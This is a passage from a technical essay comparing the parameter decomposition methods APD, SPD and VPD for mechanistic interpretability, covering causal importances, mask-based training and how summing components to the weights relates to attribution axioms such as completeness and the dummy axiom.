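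A subcomponent can be important in this sense even if removing it would leave the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues mention self-repair, where other parts of a network take over from a missing one. Suppose that two subcomponents each supply 1 to a neuron whose output cannot rise above 1. We can remove either without changing the output, but not both. The output stays at 1 under every permitted mask only if their importances sum to at least 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) are all correct. The definition alone therefore doesn't always determine how important each subcomponent is.

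Measuring importances directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict its importance. In most of the experiments, this network has 16 hidden neurons. Its only input is $v_c\cdot a$, the amount of the direction $v_c$ in the activations $a$ that reach the matrix. SPD clips the output to lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, component B reads the direction (1, −1), so on the input (1, 1) its network receives zero and can learn to output zero.

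A predictor of this kind has no information about the rest of the network, so it may rate a subcomponent as important even if a later ReLU will block that subcomponent's contribution. The SPD paper acknowledges that some subcomponents may therefore count as active when the network doesn't need them.

### Training with random masks

At each training step, SPD draws a mask for every subcomponent, rebuilds the weight matrices from the masked subcomponents and compares the outputs. If $W'(r)$ stands for the rebuilt matrices, the main loss is

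$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}=D\bigl(f(x,W'(r)),\,f(x,W)\bigr).$$

One draw per input at each step turned out to be enough. On the smallest toy networks, 40,000 steps of 4,096 inputs each gave about 164 million draws. Masking every matrix at once makes the loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise version of the loss, which masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others at their original values and averages the results.

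Random masks rule out decompositions that would pass if we tested only complete removal. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate low-rank component for every training input, chosen so that it alone reproduces the network's output on that input. One further component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, makes the components sum to the original weights, so the decomposition is faithful. It also needs only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table of the training data. With random masks, the components for other inputs remain partly present and disturb the output, so the decomposition fails. Random masks also expose most pairs of components that cancel, because the two rarely get the same mask.

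The reconstruction losses would be lowest if every importance were 1, because SPD could then remove nothing. A further penalty therefore pushes the importances down:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\bigl|g^l_c(x)\bigr|^p.$$

In sparse dictionary learning, a similar penalty on activations needs an exponent $p$ of at most 1. With $p=2$, replacing one unit of activation 1 with two units of activation ½ would reduce the penalty from 1 to ½, so training would split units needlessly. Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD also works with $p$ above 1. If we split a needed subcomponent in half, the network still needs both halves, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty roughly doubles.

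The 2-by-2 example shows how the losses balance. On the input (1, 1), component A outputs (4, 4), and a mask $m$ on A causes a mean squared error of $16(1-m)^2$. Averaged over the permitted masks, this is $\tfrac{16}{3}(1-g)^2$. If the importance penalty has $p=1$ and a weight of 0.1, the total loss is lowest at an importance of $g\approx0.99$. On the input (0.1, 0.1), A's output is ten times smaller and the error is a hundred times smaller, so the total is lowest at $g\approx0.06$. SPD gives A a low importance here because a higher one would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. An importance therefore depends on the penalty weight the researcher chooses, as well as on the network.

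The full SPD loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}.$$

The researcher must choose $\beta_3$ instead of $k$. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a much more forgiving choice, and they expect that any positive value would work in an ideal setting where inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output. Training is also smoother than in APD, because even a subcomponent with importance 0 nearly always has a mask above 0. Gradients therefore still reach it, and training can correct a wrong prediction of its importance.

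### The remainder component

VPD keeps SPD's subcomponents and causal importances but applies them to a language model, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each subcomponent has a separate importance at every position, so during a test the network runs with different weights at each position.

SPD's subcomponents sum to the original weights only approximately. VPD collects whatever is missing from each matrix in a remainder component:

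$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_{c=1}^{C}u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top.$$

The subcomponents and the remainder together sum exactly to the weights. This resembles completeness, but it follows from the definition rather than from anything VPD has learned. Bushnaq and colleagues set the remainder's importance to zero on every input. VPD masks the remainder along with the subcomponents, using any value from 0 to 1, so a decomposition does worse on the tests if it leaves part of the computation in the remainder.

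The tests are imperfect, and a remainder can have any rank, so it could hold something far more complicated than a subcomponent. VPD therefore also penalises the remainder's size, using the same formula as SPD's faithfulness penalty. The coefficient is ten million, and at the end of training this term still made up about 24.0 of a total loss of 24.6. Some remainder was probably unavoidable, because VPD gives each query and key matrix, which attention layers use to compute their scores, only 512 subcomponents. These matrices are 768 by 768, and if one has a rank above 512, its subcomponents cannot sum to it.

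The method also replaces SPD's many tiny importance predictors with a single transformer, the type of network that language models use. The transformer reads the activations entering all 24 matrices and predicts all 38,912 importances together. Based on its reported dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model under study. It can also use text that comes after the current position, which the language model cannot.

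In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that a complicated predictor is less of a concern in parameter decomposition than in sparse dictionary learning, where one might detect a feature that the network does not represent. That seems fair, since the predictor in SPD only sets limits on the masks, and removal tests check those limits. Still, we rely on the predictor to identify which subcomponents an input needs, and it is a large network that nobody has interpreted.

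### Searching for harmful masks

A loss averaged over random masks can be small even if some masks severely change the output. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift one output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With all of them present, the shifts cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, because most of the shifts still cancel. A mask that keeps every subcomponent that raises the output and removes every one that lowers it changes the output by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with random masks alone left decompositions vulnerable to such masks.

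VPD therefore looks for harmful masks by gradient ascent. It computes how the output error changes with each number $r_c$ in the mask formula and moves these numbers in the direction that increases the error. After every move, it resets any number below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The importances still limit the masks, so the search cannot change the mask value of a subcomponent with importance 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor to lower the resulting error.

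A search that could choose masks freely for each input would be too strict. Theories of computation in superposition predict that inactive circuits add a little noise of random sign, as in the example with 10,000 subcomponents. Tuning the masks to one input could exploit that noise and make a good decomposition fail. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise only faults that appear on many inputs under the same ablation, so they use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition.

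Starting a new search at every training step would take too long, so VPD keeps its $r_c$ values from one batch to the next and improves them by three steps per batch. Each text in a batch has its own values, but the texts change with every batch, which limits how closely the values can fit any one text. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut lacks a firm justification, since the search might get stuck and stop finding harmful masks. Their evaluations therefore start from new values and take more steps.

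VPD also keeps the random masks and gives them equal weight. Without them, training can stall early or favor the worst case over the average one. SPD's layerwise loss would need 24 runs of this model per step, one for each matrix. VPD instead masks a random selection of one to 24 matrices in a single run.

A smaller change in VPD was to rule out negative masks. SPD had allowed slightly negative masks so that gradients would still reach the predictor when it marked a subcomponent as fully removable. The VPD team found that these masks made training unstable. Without them, much of the needless splitting that SPD had shown under a heavy importance penalty disappeared.

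### Ping pong circuits and the frequency penalty

Rank-one subcomponents can still contain several unrelated mechanisms, as in the theoretical network whose 64 circuits could collapse into eight rank-one matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues took its design from Gibson (2025), *Ping pong computation in superposition*. The design divides each layer into blocks of neurons and assigns a pair of blocks to every circuit. Exactly one circuit is active on each run, and its data alternates between its two blocks from one layer to the next. A large negative bias keeps all the other blocks inactive, so the circuits share neurons without interference.

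The version in the VPD paper has layers only 21 neurons wide. Its circuits fall into groups of eight that share their starting neurons or their target neurons, so each group can merge into one rank-one matrix. If eight circuits share their starting neurons and one of them is active, the merged matrix also sends signals to the other seven circuits' target neurons, but the negative bias keeps those neurons inactive. The merged subcomponent therefore passes the same removal tests as the separate ones. The network needs one subcomponent per run either way, so the importance penalty is the same for eight merged subcomponents as for 64 separate ones.

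In the trained decompositions, some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs. Each did one job when the activations pointed strongly along $v$ and the other when they pointed strongly in the opposite direction.

VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all positions in a batch, which is roughly the number of positions that need subcomponent $c$. With $BT$ for the number of positions in the batch, the penalty is

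$$\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_l\sum_c s^l_c\,\log_2\bigl(1+s^l_c\bigr).$$

VPD's batches contained 32,768 positions. If the 64 ping pong circuits were equally common, each would be active at 512 positions. Keeping the circuits as separate subcomponents would now give a lower frequency penalty, about 9 per position, compared with about 12 if they were merged into eight subcomponents that were each active at 4,096 positions.

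The incentive to separate circuits is weak when they sometimes act together. VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty. If two equally common circuits can share a rank-one matrix, and 1,000 positions in a batch need at least one of them, merging the circuits gives a lower combined penalty once more than about 8% of those positions need both.

Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the logarithm with an argument about numerical precision. If we store a subcomponent's entries with $b$ bits, the rounding error is proportional to $2^{-b}$. Assume that this error does no harm where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that wherever it is important, it adds an amount proportional to the $n$-th power of the error. A subcomponent that is important $s$ times then causes total damage proportional to $s\,2^{-nb}$. Keeping the damage below a fixed limit requires

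$$b>\frac1n\log_2 s+\text{constant}.$$

With $n=2$, for example, a subcomponent that is important 16 times as often requires two more bits of precision. If we count these bits every time the subcomponent is important, the total description length contains a term proportional to $s\log_2 s$, as in the penalty.

The argument for the penalty depends on counting a subcomponent's bits each time it is used. That makes sense for someone who studies one input at a time and must inspect the active subcomponents afresh. Someone who received the full list of subcomponents once would count the bits only once, and splitting a frequently used subcomponent would then make the description longer. The argument therefore supports the penalty only for studying inputs one at a time. The VPD team say they chose the penalty's form largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best one.

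### A changing exponent

Ideally, the importance penalty would count the subcomponents with an importance above zero. Gradient descent cannot lower a count gradually, so VPD approaches this penalty by changing its exponent $p$ during training. It starts with $p=2$, which is easier to optimise, and lowers $p$ steadily to 0.4 over 400,000 steps. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty when $p=2$ but about 0.4 when $p=0.4$. This increase pushes small importances towards zero. The frequency penalty uses the same exponent.

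The change also affects the two subcomponents that can stand in for each other. Under $p=2$, the penalty is 0.5 for importances of (½, ½) and 1 for (1, 0), so it is lower when the two share importance. Under $p=0.4$, the penalty for sharing rises to about 1.5 while the penalty for (1, 0) stays at 1, so it is lower when one is rated fully important and the other removable.

### Grouping subcomponents after training

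VPD includes an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents into components. It scores each grouping by a description length of the same form as APD's, with groups of subcomponents in place of components. The procedure starts with every subcomponent on its own and merges groups in pairs, usually picking one of the mergers that give the shortest description. It then keeps the grouping from the point where further merging stopped shortening the description. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used these groups, because they found most single subcomponents interpretable.

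Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the removal tests stricter than they need to be. VPD requires two unneeded subcomponents to be removable independently, but if they belong to the same component, they would only need to be removable together and by the same amount.

The three methods enforce the criteria as follows.

| Criterion | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | Penalty on the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components | The same penalty, averaged over the weights | A remainder component makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small |
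| Minimality | Only the components with the highest attributions stay, $k$ per input on average, and they must reproduce the output | Penalty on learned causal importances, with a fixed exponent | The same penalty, with an exponent that falls from 2 to 0.4 |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Part of the definition of an inactive component, but training tests only the removal of all unselected components at once | Random masks on all matrices together and on one matrix at a time | Random and harmful masks on random selections of matrices, including the remainder |
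| Simplicity | Penalty on the size of the singular values, in place of rank | Every subcomponent has rank one | Every subcomponent has rank one, and a further penalty discourages frequent use |

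## Whether summing to the weights amounts to completeness

Faithfulness and completeness both require parts to add up to a whole. Faithfulness adds vectors of weights. For a network with $N$ weights it amounts to $N$ equations, one per weight, and no input appears in any of them:

$$\theta^*=\sum_{c}P_c.$$

Completeness adds scores. If $a_{c,o}(x)$ is the contribution of component $c$ to output $o$ on the input $x$, completeness requires a separate equation for every input and every output:

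$$\sum_{c}a_{c,o}(x)=f_o(x,\theta^*)-f_o(x,0).$$

The baseline here is the network with every component removed, so all the decomposed weights are zero. Biases stay in place because APD and SPD don't decompose them.

A list of components has no scores, so it is neither complete nor incomplete until someone chooses a scoring rule. We therefore need to know which rules turn a faithful sum into a complete attribution. Unless we name a source, the derivations below follow from the definitions and do not come from the papers.

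### When the output is linear in the weights

Suppose that, for any fixed input, the output is a linear function of the weights, as in a network with a single matrix. We can run the network with each component as its only weights and take the result as that component's score. Linearity then gives

$$f(x,\theta^*)=f\Bigl(x,\sum_cP_c\Bigr)=\sum_cf(x,P_c),$$

and $f(x,0)=0$, so the scores are complete. On the input (1, 0), the earlier 2-by-2 matrix $W=A+B$ outputs (3, 1). Component A outputs (2, 2) and component B outputs (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1).

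Completeness implies faithfulness here only if the inputs are varied enough. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1), then A alone produces all of W's outputs. A's scores are complete on that data, but A does not equal W. Two linearly independent inputs would be enough, because the outputs on them determine a 2-by-2 matrix.

A network can be linear in its input without being linear in its weights. Take $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ with $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, and treat each weight as a component. The components (2, 0) and (0, 3) sum to the weights. On the input 1, the network outputs 0 with either component alone and 6 with both. Adding the components' separate outputs therefore doesn't give the full network's output when the weights of two layers are multiplied together.

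The argument still applies to the output of each matrix inside a larger network, because that output is linear in the matrix's entries when the activations are fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues use this in the VPD paper to study attention. An attention score multiplies the outputs of two matrices, so it splits into one contribution for each pair of subcomponents, one from each matrix. These contributions sum exactly to the score if we include the remainders. The exact split doesn't carry through the softmax, because each attention weight depends on all the scores together.

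### Integrated gradients over the weights

Integrated gradients give a complete attribution for nonlinear networks too. Instead of moving the input from a baseline to its actual value, we can hold the input fixed and move the weights in a straight line from zero to $\theta^*$. The score of component $c$ for one output is

$$a_c(x)=\int_0^1\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x,\alpha\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\,d\alpha.$$

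Adding the scores replaces the components by their sum, which is $\theta^*$ if the decomposition is faithful:

$$\sum_ca_c(x)=\int_0^1\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x,\alpha\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta^*_i\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f(x,\alpha\theta^*)\,d\alpha=f(x,\theta^*)-f(x,0).$$

The last step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, as does Sundararajan and colleagues' proof for input features. So under this rule every faithful decomposition has a complete attribution, whether or not its components are meaningful.

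Let $F(m)=f(x,\sum_cm_cP_c)$ be the output as a function of the masks, where $m_c$ is the mask on component $c$. Integrated gradients from all masks at 0 to all masks at 1 are complete for any set of vectors $P_c$, faithful or not. They sum to the output of the network with weights $\sum_cP_c$, minus the baseline. Faithfulness ensures that this is the network we set out to explain; complete scores don't establish this, because different weights can give the same outputs. For example, components that sum to $(2,\tfrac12)$ have complete scores for the one-neuron network with weights (1, 1), since both sets of weights compute the same function.

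The choice of baseline also affects what a complete attribution covers. VPD does not decompose a language model's embedding matrices, which convert tokens to activations and back. The model adds each layer's output to a running total, so if we remove every component, the current token's embedding passes straight through to the prediction. A complete attribution would account only for the difference between the full model and this simple one.

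### Plain gradients count the output once per layer

APD uses the gradient at the trained weights alone, without integrating. Consider a ReLU network with $L$ layers, one feeding into the next, and no biases. If we multiply all its weights by a positive number $\alpha$, each layer multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so

$$f(x,\alpha\theta)=\alpha^L f(x,\theta).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha=1$ gives a result known as Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. For a faithful decomposition, it yields

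$$\sum_c\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\theta^*_i=L\,f(x,\theta^*).$$

The plain gradient scores add up to $L$ times the output. For example, let $f(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ with $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$ and $x=1$, and again make each weight a component. The output is 6. Its gradient is 3 with respect to $w_1$ and 2 with respect to $w_2$, so the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients give each component a score of 3.

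The scores within any one layer add up to the output, because the output is proportional to each matrix separately. The overcount comes from adding scores from different layers.

In this kind of network, every integrated gradient score is $1/L$ times the plain gradient score, so both methods rank the components identically. Switching to integrated gradients, a remedy Braun and colleagues suggest, would not change which components APD selects if the path ran straight from zero weights. The switch could change the selection in networks with biases, a softmax or connections that skip layers.

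In the toy model of superposition with unit-length columns and biases of −0.31, the component $Z^{(1)}$ had a plain gradient score of 2 for the first output, but removing it lowered that output by only 0.69. Scaling the weights by $\alpha$ makes the first output $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha^2-0.31)$. Integrating the gradient along this path gives $Z^{(1)}$ a score of 0.69, which equals both the network's output and the effect of removing the component.

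APD's root mean square over the outputs discards the signs of these scores, which breaks completeness even in a network with one matrix. On the input (1, 0), A's score is $\sqrt{(4+4)/2}=2$ and B's is 1. Their sum is 3, but the root mean square of the full output (3, 1) is about 2.24. By the triangle inequality, such scores add up to at least the root mean square of the summed signed scores, and to more whenever components change the outputs in different directions. The components 5, 3 and −3 from the earlier one-weight network are an extreme case, because 3 and −3 cancel in the output but their scores do not, so the scores add up to $11|x|$ for an output of $5x$.

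This matters little for APD, which needs only a ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend completeness for cases where the network's output is used as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label. The causal importances in SPD and VPD are even less like shares of an output. On the input (1, 0), the network needs both A and B, so each has an importance near 1 regardless of the size of its contribution.

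### Completeness for hidden units

Researchers had extended completeness from inputs to the inside of a network years before parameter decomposition. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden neuron $y$ as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

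The conductances of all the neurons in a single hidden layer add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, because the chain rule splits the effect of each input among the neurons that carry it. The same is true of every hidden layer, so adding conductances over $H$ layers gives $H$ times the difference. Gradient scores of weights overcount in the same way, because the layers act one after another and the output depends fully on each.

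*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is a form of path integrated gradients. The path consists of the values the hidden neurons take as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. Conductance and integrated gradients over masks therefore both integrate gradients along a path, but they differ in what varies along it.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared conductance with the effect of removing filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image) from an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the classifier's score. The gradient multiplied by the neuron's activation, a simpler measure that is not complete, had a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard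 this as an artefact, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. That is a fair objection to using this test to choose an attribution method, but parameter decomposition needs to predict the effects of removal, and in this experiment completeness did not improve the prediction.

### What a complete attribution can hide

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that completeness can make an attribution less informative about how a model would respond to changes. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

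Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any input, any feature, any number and any behaviour as the feature varies near the input, there is a model that has that behaviour and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that number as its attribution. The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the class of models is rich enough to include suitable piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks are.

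With a single feature, completeness fixes the feature's attribution at $f(x)-f(x')$. Suppose two models both output 0 at the baseline 0 and 1 at the input 2, but near 2 one model's output rises as the feature increases and the other's falls. The feature gets an attribution of 1 in both models, so the attribution cannot show whether increasing the feature would raise the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a statistical test. Someone sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, for instance that it is sensitive to a feature or that it is not. The test's specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any complete and linear method,

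$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin. For small enough changes, the plain gradient can achieve 1 on both, although it is not complete.

These guarantees concern the worst case, but the problem also appears on average. For models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, a complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under the baselines that Bilodeau and colleagues consider. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

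The theorems do not transfer directly to components. They require a feature that can move in both directions, while a component in the full network has its mask at the upper limit of 1. They also concern what one can infer about an unknown member of a rich class of models, whereas the network under study is known. The same ambiguity nevertheless arises with two components and a single neuron. Compare

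$$F(m)=\min(m_1+m_2,\,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(m)=\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1+m_2-1).$$

Suppose two networks, $F$ and $G$, each have two components and output 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent. The components play interchangeable roles within each network, so any complete and symmetric attribution must give each component ½ in both networks. But removing either component alone leaves $F$'s output unchanged and lowers $G$'s to 0.

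A complete attribution therefore cannot in general show how many components an input needs, which is what minimality is about. Comparing several such attributions would not help in this example. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more broadly that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar scores. SPD and VPD instead remove components and run the network again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

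### How little the sum secures on its own

Any set of vectors can be part of a faithful decomposition if one more vector makes up the difference between their sum and the target network's weights. The VPD paper's hypothetical lookup table of training data relies on this, as does an older example from Braun and colleagues. They take a set of expert networks, each specialised in one task that the target can do, whose weights are unrelated to how the target works. On each input, one expert is enough to match the target's performance, and a final component makes up the difference in weights.

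A version with two weights shows that checking for completeness does not reveal the problem either. The network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ with weights (2, 3) outputs 6 on the input 1. Networks with weights (1, 6) and (3, 2) also output 6, so they can serve as the experts.

| Component | Weights | Output on its own | Integrated gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (1, 6) | 6 | 7.5 |
| Expert 2 | (3, 2) | 6 | 6.5 |
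| Absorbing component | (−2, −5) | 0 | −8 |
| All three together | (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |

The components' weights add up to the target's weights and their scores add up to its output, so the problem appears only when some components are left out. If we remove the absorbing component, the weights become (4, 8) and the output rises to 32. If we remove only the second expert, the weights become (−1, 1) and the output falls to 0.

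APD's own scores detect this case. Ignoring signs, the plain gradient scores are 15, 13 and 16, so APD would select the absorbing component if it kept one component per input. That component outputs 0, so the minimality penalty would be large. The absorbing component scores highly because it has to offset both experts, but it is not guaranteed to always rank first.

In VPD, an exact sum is no longer a test of the decomposition, because the remainder would make the sum exact even if every subcomponent were zero. The decomposition can still fail the requirement that the remainder be removable on every input. On the language model, removing the remainder while keeping all the subcomponents slightly reduced accuracy.

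VPD gives each matrix its own remainder and masks the remainders independently, so requiring them to be removable does not reduce parameter faithfulness to behavioural faithfulness. Removing all of them at once tests only whether the subcomponents reproduce the output. Take the network with weights (1, 1) again, and suppose that the subcomponents sum to $(2,\tfrac12)$. The remainders are −1 in the first layer and ½ in the second. Removing both leaves the output at $x$ for positive inputs. Removing only the first gives weights (2, 1) and an output of $2x$, and removing only the second gives $(1,\tfrac12)$ and an output of $\tfrac12x$. Removing only one remainder can therefore distinguish two sets of weights that compute the same function.

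### Whether the sum prevents splitting

In their thought experiment about a linear layer, Braun and colleagues make the stronger claim that requiring the components to sum to the weights stops a method from splitting the layer into ever more components. The SPD paper repeats the argument and supports it with an experiment on a small network containing an identity matrix.

An identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, also provides a counterexample to the argument as it stands. Take five vectors $f_1,\dots,f_5$ of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Then

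$$0.4\sum_{k=1}^{5}f_kf_k^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

So five rank-one pieces can sum exactly to a rank-two matrix, and the same construction works for a hundred, which means the sum alone does not limit the number of pieces.

However, the pieces do badly on minimality. Given the input $f_1$, the piece $0.4f_1f_1^\top$ outputs $0.4f_1$, and the other four supply the remaining 60%. The network therefore needs all five pieces on this input, whereas splitting the identity along two perpendicular axes would require at most two.

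Suppose each piece must reproduce the output by itself on at least one non-zero input. A piece $uv^\top$ that returns some non-zero vector $x$ unchanged satisfies $u(v\cdot x)=x$. Taking the dot product with $v$ gives $(v\cdot u)(v\cdot x)=v\cdot x$. Since $v\cdot x$ cannot be zero, $v\cdot u=1$, which is the trace of the piece (the sum of its diagonal entries). The traces of $M$ such pieces add up to $M$, and the identity matrix in $d$ dimensions has trace $d$, so the pieces can sum to the identity only if $M=d$.

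Together, the sum and sufficiency rule out the split if every piece must be sufficient for some input. An absorbing component gets around this condition. If we enlarge the five pieces to $f_kf_k^\top$, each returns its own vector exactly. They add up to 2.5 times the identity, and a sixth component equal to −1.5 times the identity restores the correct sum. That component is not needed for any input, and each of the five vectors still requires only one piece.

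Removal tests rule out this decomposition. If we remove the absorbing component and keep all five pieces, the output on the input $f_1$ is 2.5 times as large as it should be. If we keep only the first piece and its neighbour $f_2f_2^\top$, the output is about 13% too long and points 15 degrees away from $f_1$.

Unlike the earlier papers, the VPD paper says that the key reason for the absence of splitting is that unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a bad decomposition that splits a mechanism into many subcomponents instead of two, each matching one activation vector from the training data. Under random or harmful masks, other subcomponents remain partly present and make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction, as in the pentagon. This explanation is better because it also deals with absorbing components. The sum still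 has a role because it ties the subcomponents to the network's actual weights before the tests begin.

### Different weights for the same function

Completeness compares attributions with outputs, so it remains meaningful if we replace a network with another that computes the same function. Implementation invariance requires the attributions themselves to stay the same after such a replacement. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network may have more weights than it needs, so training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function. They consider it undesirable for attributions to vary as a result. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that, without this axiom, attributions may carry information about the architecture and other implementation details.

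Parameter decomposition studies exactly that information. Two networks might give identical answers on every input even though one stores a table and the other follows a general rule, and a method that obeyed the axiom could not tell them apart. Still, not every kind of dependence on the weights is desirable.

Some changes to a network's weights should make no difference, and a decomposition can carry over to the new weights. Suppose we double the first-layer weights of a ReLU network without biases and halve its second-layer weights. If we rescale every component in the same way, the new components sum to the new weights, and the network gives the same output as before under every combination of masks. The components needed on each input stay the same, as do their gradient scores. For example, the networks with weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) have different components but the same scores, because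 both have the masked output $m_1m_2x$ for positive inputs.

APD's training penalties can still differ between (1, 1) and (2, ½). With $p=1$, the simplicity penalty in this example is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 2.5 for (2, ½). The ranks are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the measure APD uses in place of rank.

A deeper problem, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge, is that a mechanism's rank depends on how its computation is divided among layers. Suppose a mechanism uses two neurons that both read the direction $v$ and write to the direction $u$. If they are in the same layer, the mechanism has rank one in each of the layer's input and output matrices, for a total of two. If they are in successive layers, with a connection that carries $v$ past the first neuron unchanged, the mechanism involves four matrices and has a total rank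 of four. It may compute exactly the same thing, but its rank contributes twice as much to APD's description length.

Braun and colleagues expect that APD can still find components that extend over many layers, but that this may be harder. The same problem arises in SPD and VPD, whose subcomponents each lie in a single matrix. In the same example, the mechanism in one layer requires two subcomponents and the one spread over two layers requires four, so the importance penalty also doubles. Grouping the subcomponents after training can reunite the mechanism, but the penalty has already influenced which subcomponents the method learned.

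A solution would need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on how the computation is split across layers. Braun and colleagues tentatively suggest adapting the local learning coefficient, which measures how much the weights can vary without making the network perform worse. They do not develop the idea, and the VPD paper, published more than a year later, still lists a general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity as an open problem.

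## Whether an unneeded component is a dummy

The dummy axiom and the minimality criterion both concern parts that make no difference to the output. Every component that is a dummy on a given input is unneeded on that input, but some unneeded components are not dummies.

To compare the two ideas, we can treat the components as players in one of Shapley's games. For a fixed input, let $v(S)$ be the network's output when we keep only the components in the set $S$, minus its output when we remove every component, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$. If the network has several outputs, each has its own game. As in the comparison with completeness, results without a named source follow from the definitions and do not come from the papers.

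### Null while the needed components are present

Let $N$ be the set of all components and $K$ the set that the input needs. If we leave partial removal aside for a moment, mechanistic faithfulness requires

$$v(S)=v(N)\quad\text{for every }S\text{ with }K\subseteq S\subseteq N.$$

If $S$ contains the set $K$ of needed components, so does $S\cup\{j\}$ for any unneeded component $j$, and therefore $v(S\cup\{j\})=v(S)$. A null player must satisfy this equation for every $S$, including sets that lack some of the needed components. Suppose a network has ten components and an input needs three. An unneeded component could join 512 sets, of which 64 contain all three needed components. Mechanistic faithfulness does not constrain the effect of adding it to the other 448.

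Unneeded components are therefore null players in a smaller game, in which the needed components are always present and only the others can join or leave. Shapley's definition of a carrier is stricter than mechanistic faithfulness. If the set $K$ of needed components is a carrier, then $v(S)=v(S\cap K)$ for every $S$, so every set that contains $K$ has the same value, as mechanistic faithfulness requires. But mechanistic faithfulness doesn't make $K$ a carrier, because it doesn't restrict what the other components can do when part of $K$ is missing.

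When causal importances are ideal, every dummy is unneeded. Suppose a component's mask has no effect on the output for a given input, whatever the other masks are. Lowering the component's importance to 0 widens the range of that mask, so the output stays the same under every permitted combination of masks, while the importance penalty falls. Importances that minimise the penalty without changing the output are therefore 0 for every such component. With ideal importances, SPD and VPD therefore satisfy the dummy axiom on each input, although a trained predictor can still give a dummy a positive importance by mistake.

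This argument depends on masks that can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas Shapley's players are either present or absent. Suppose two neurons combine so that a component with mask $m$ produces the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m-\tfrac12)$. The output is 0 whether the component is fully present or absent, so the component is a null player. But the output is ½ when $m=\tfrac12$, so SPD and VPD should count the component as needed.

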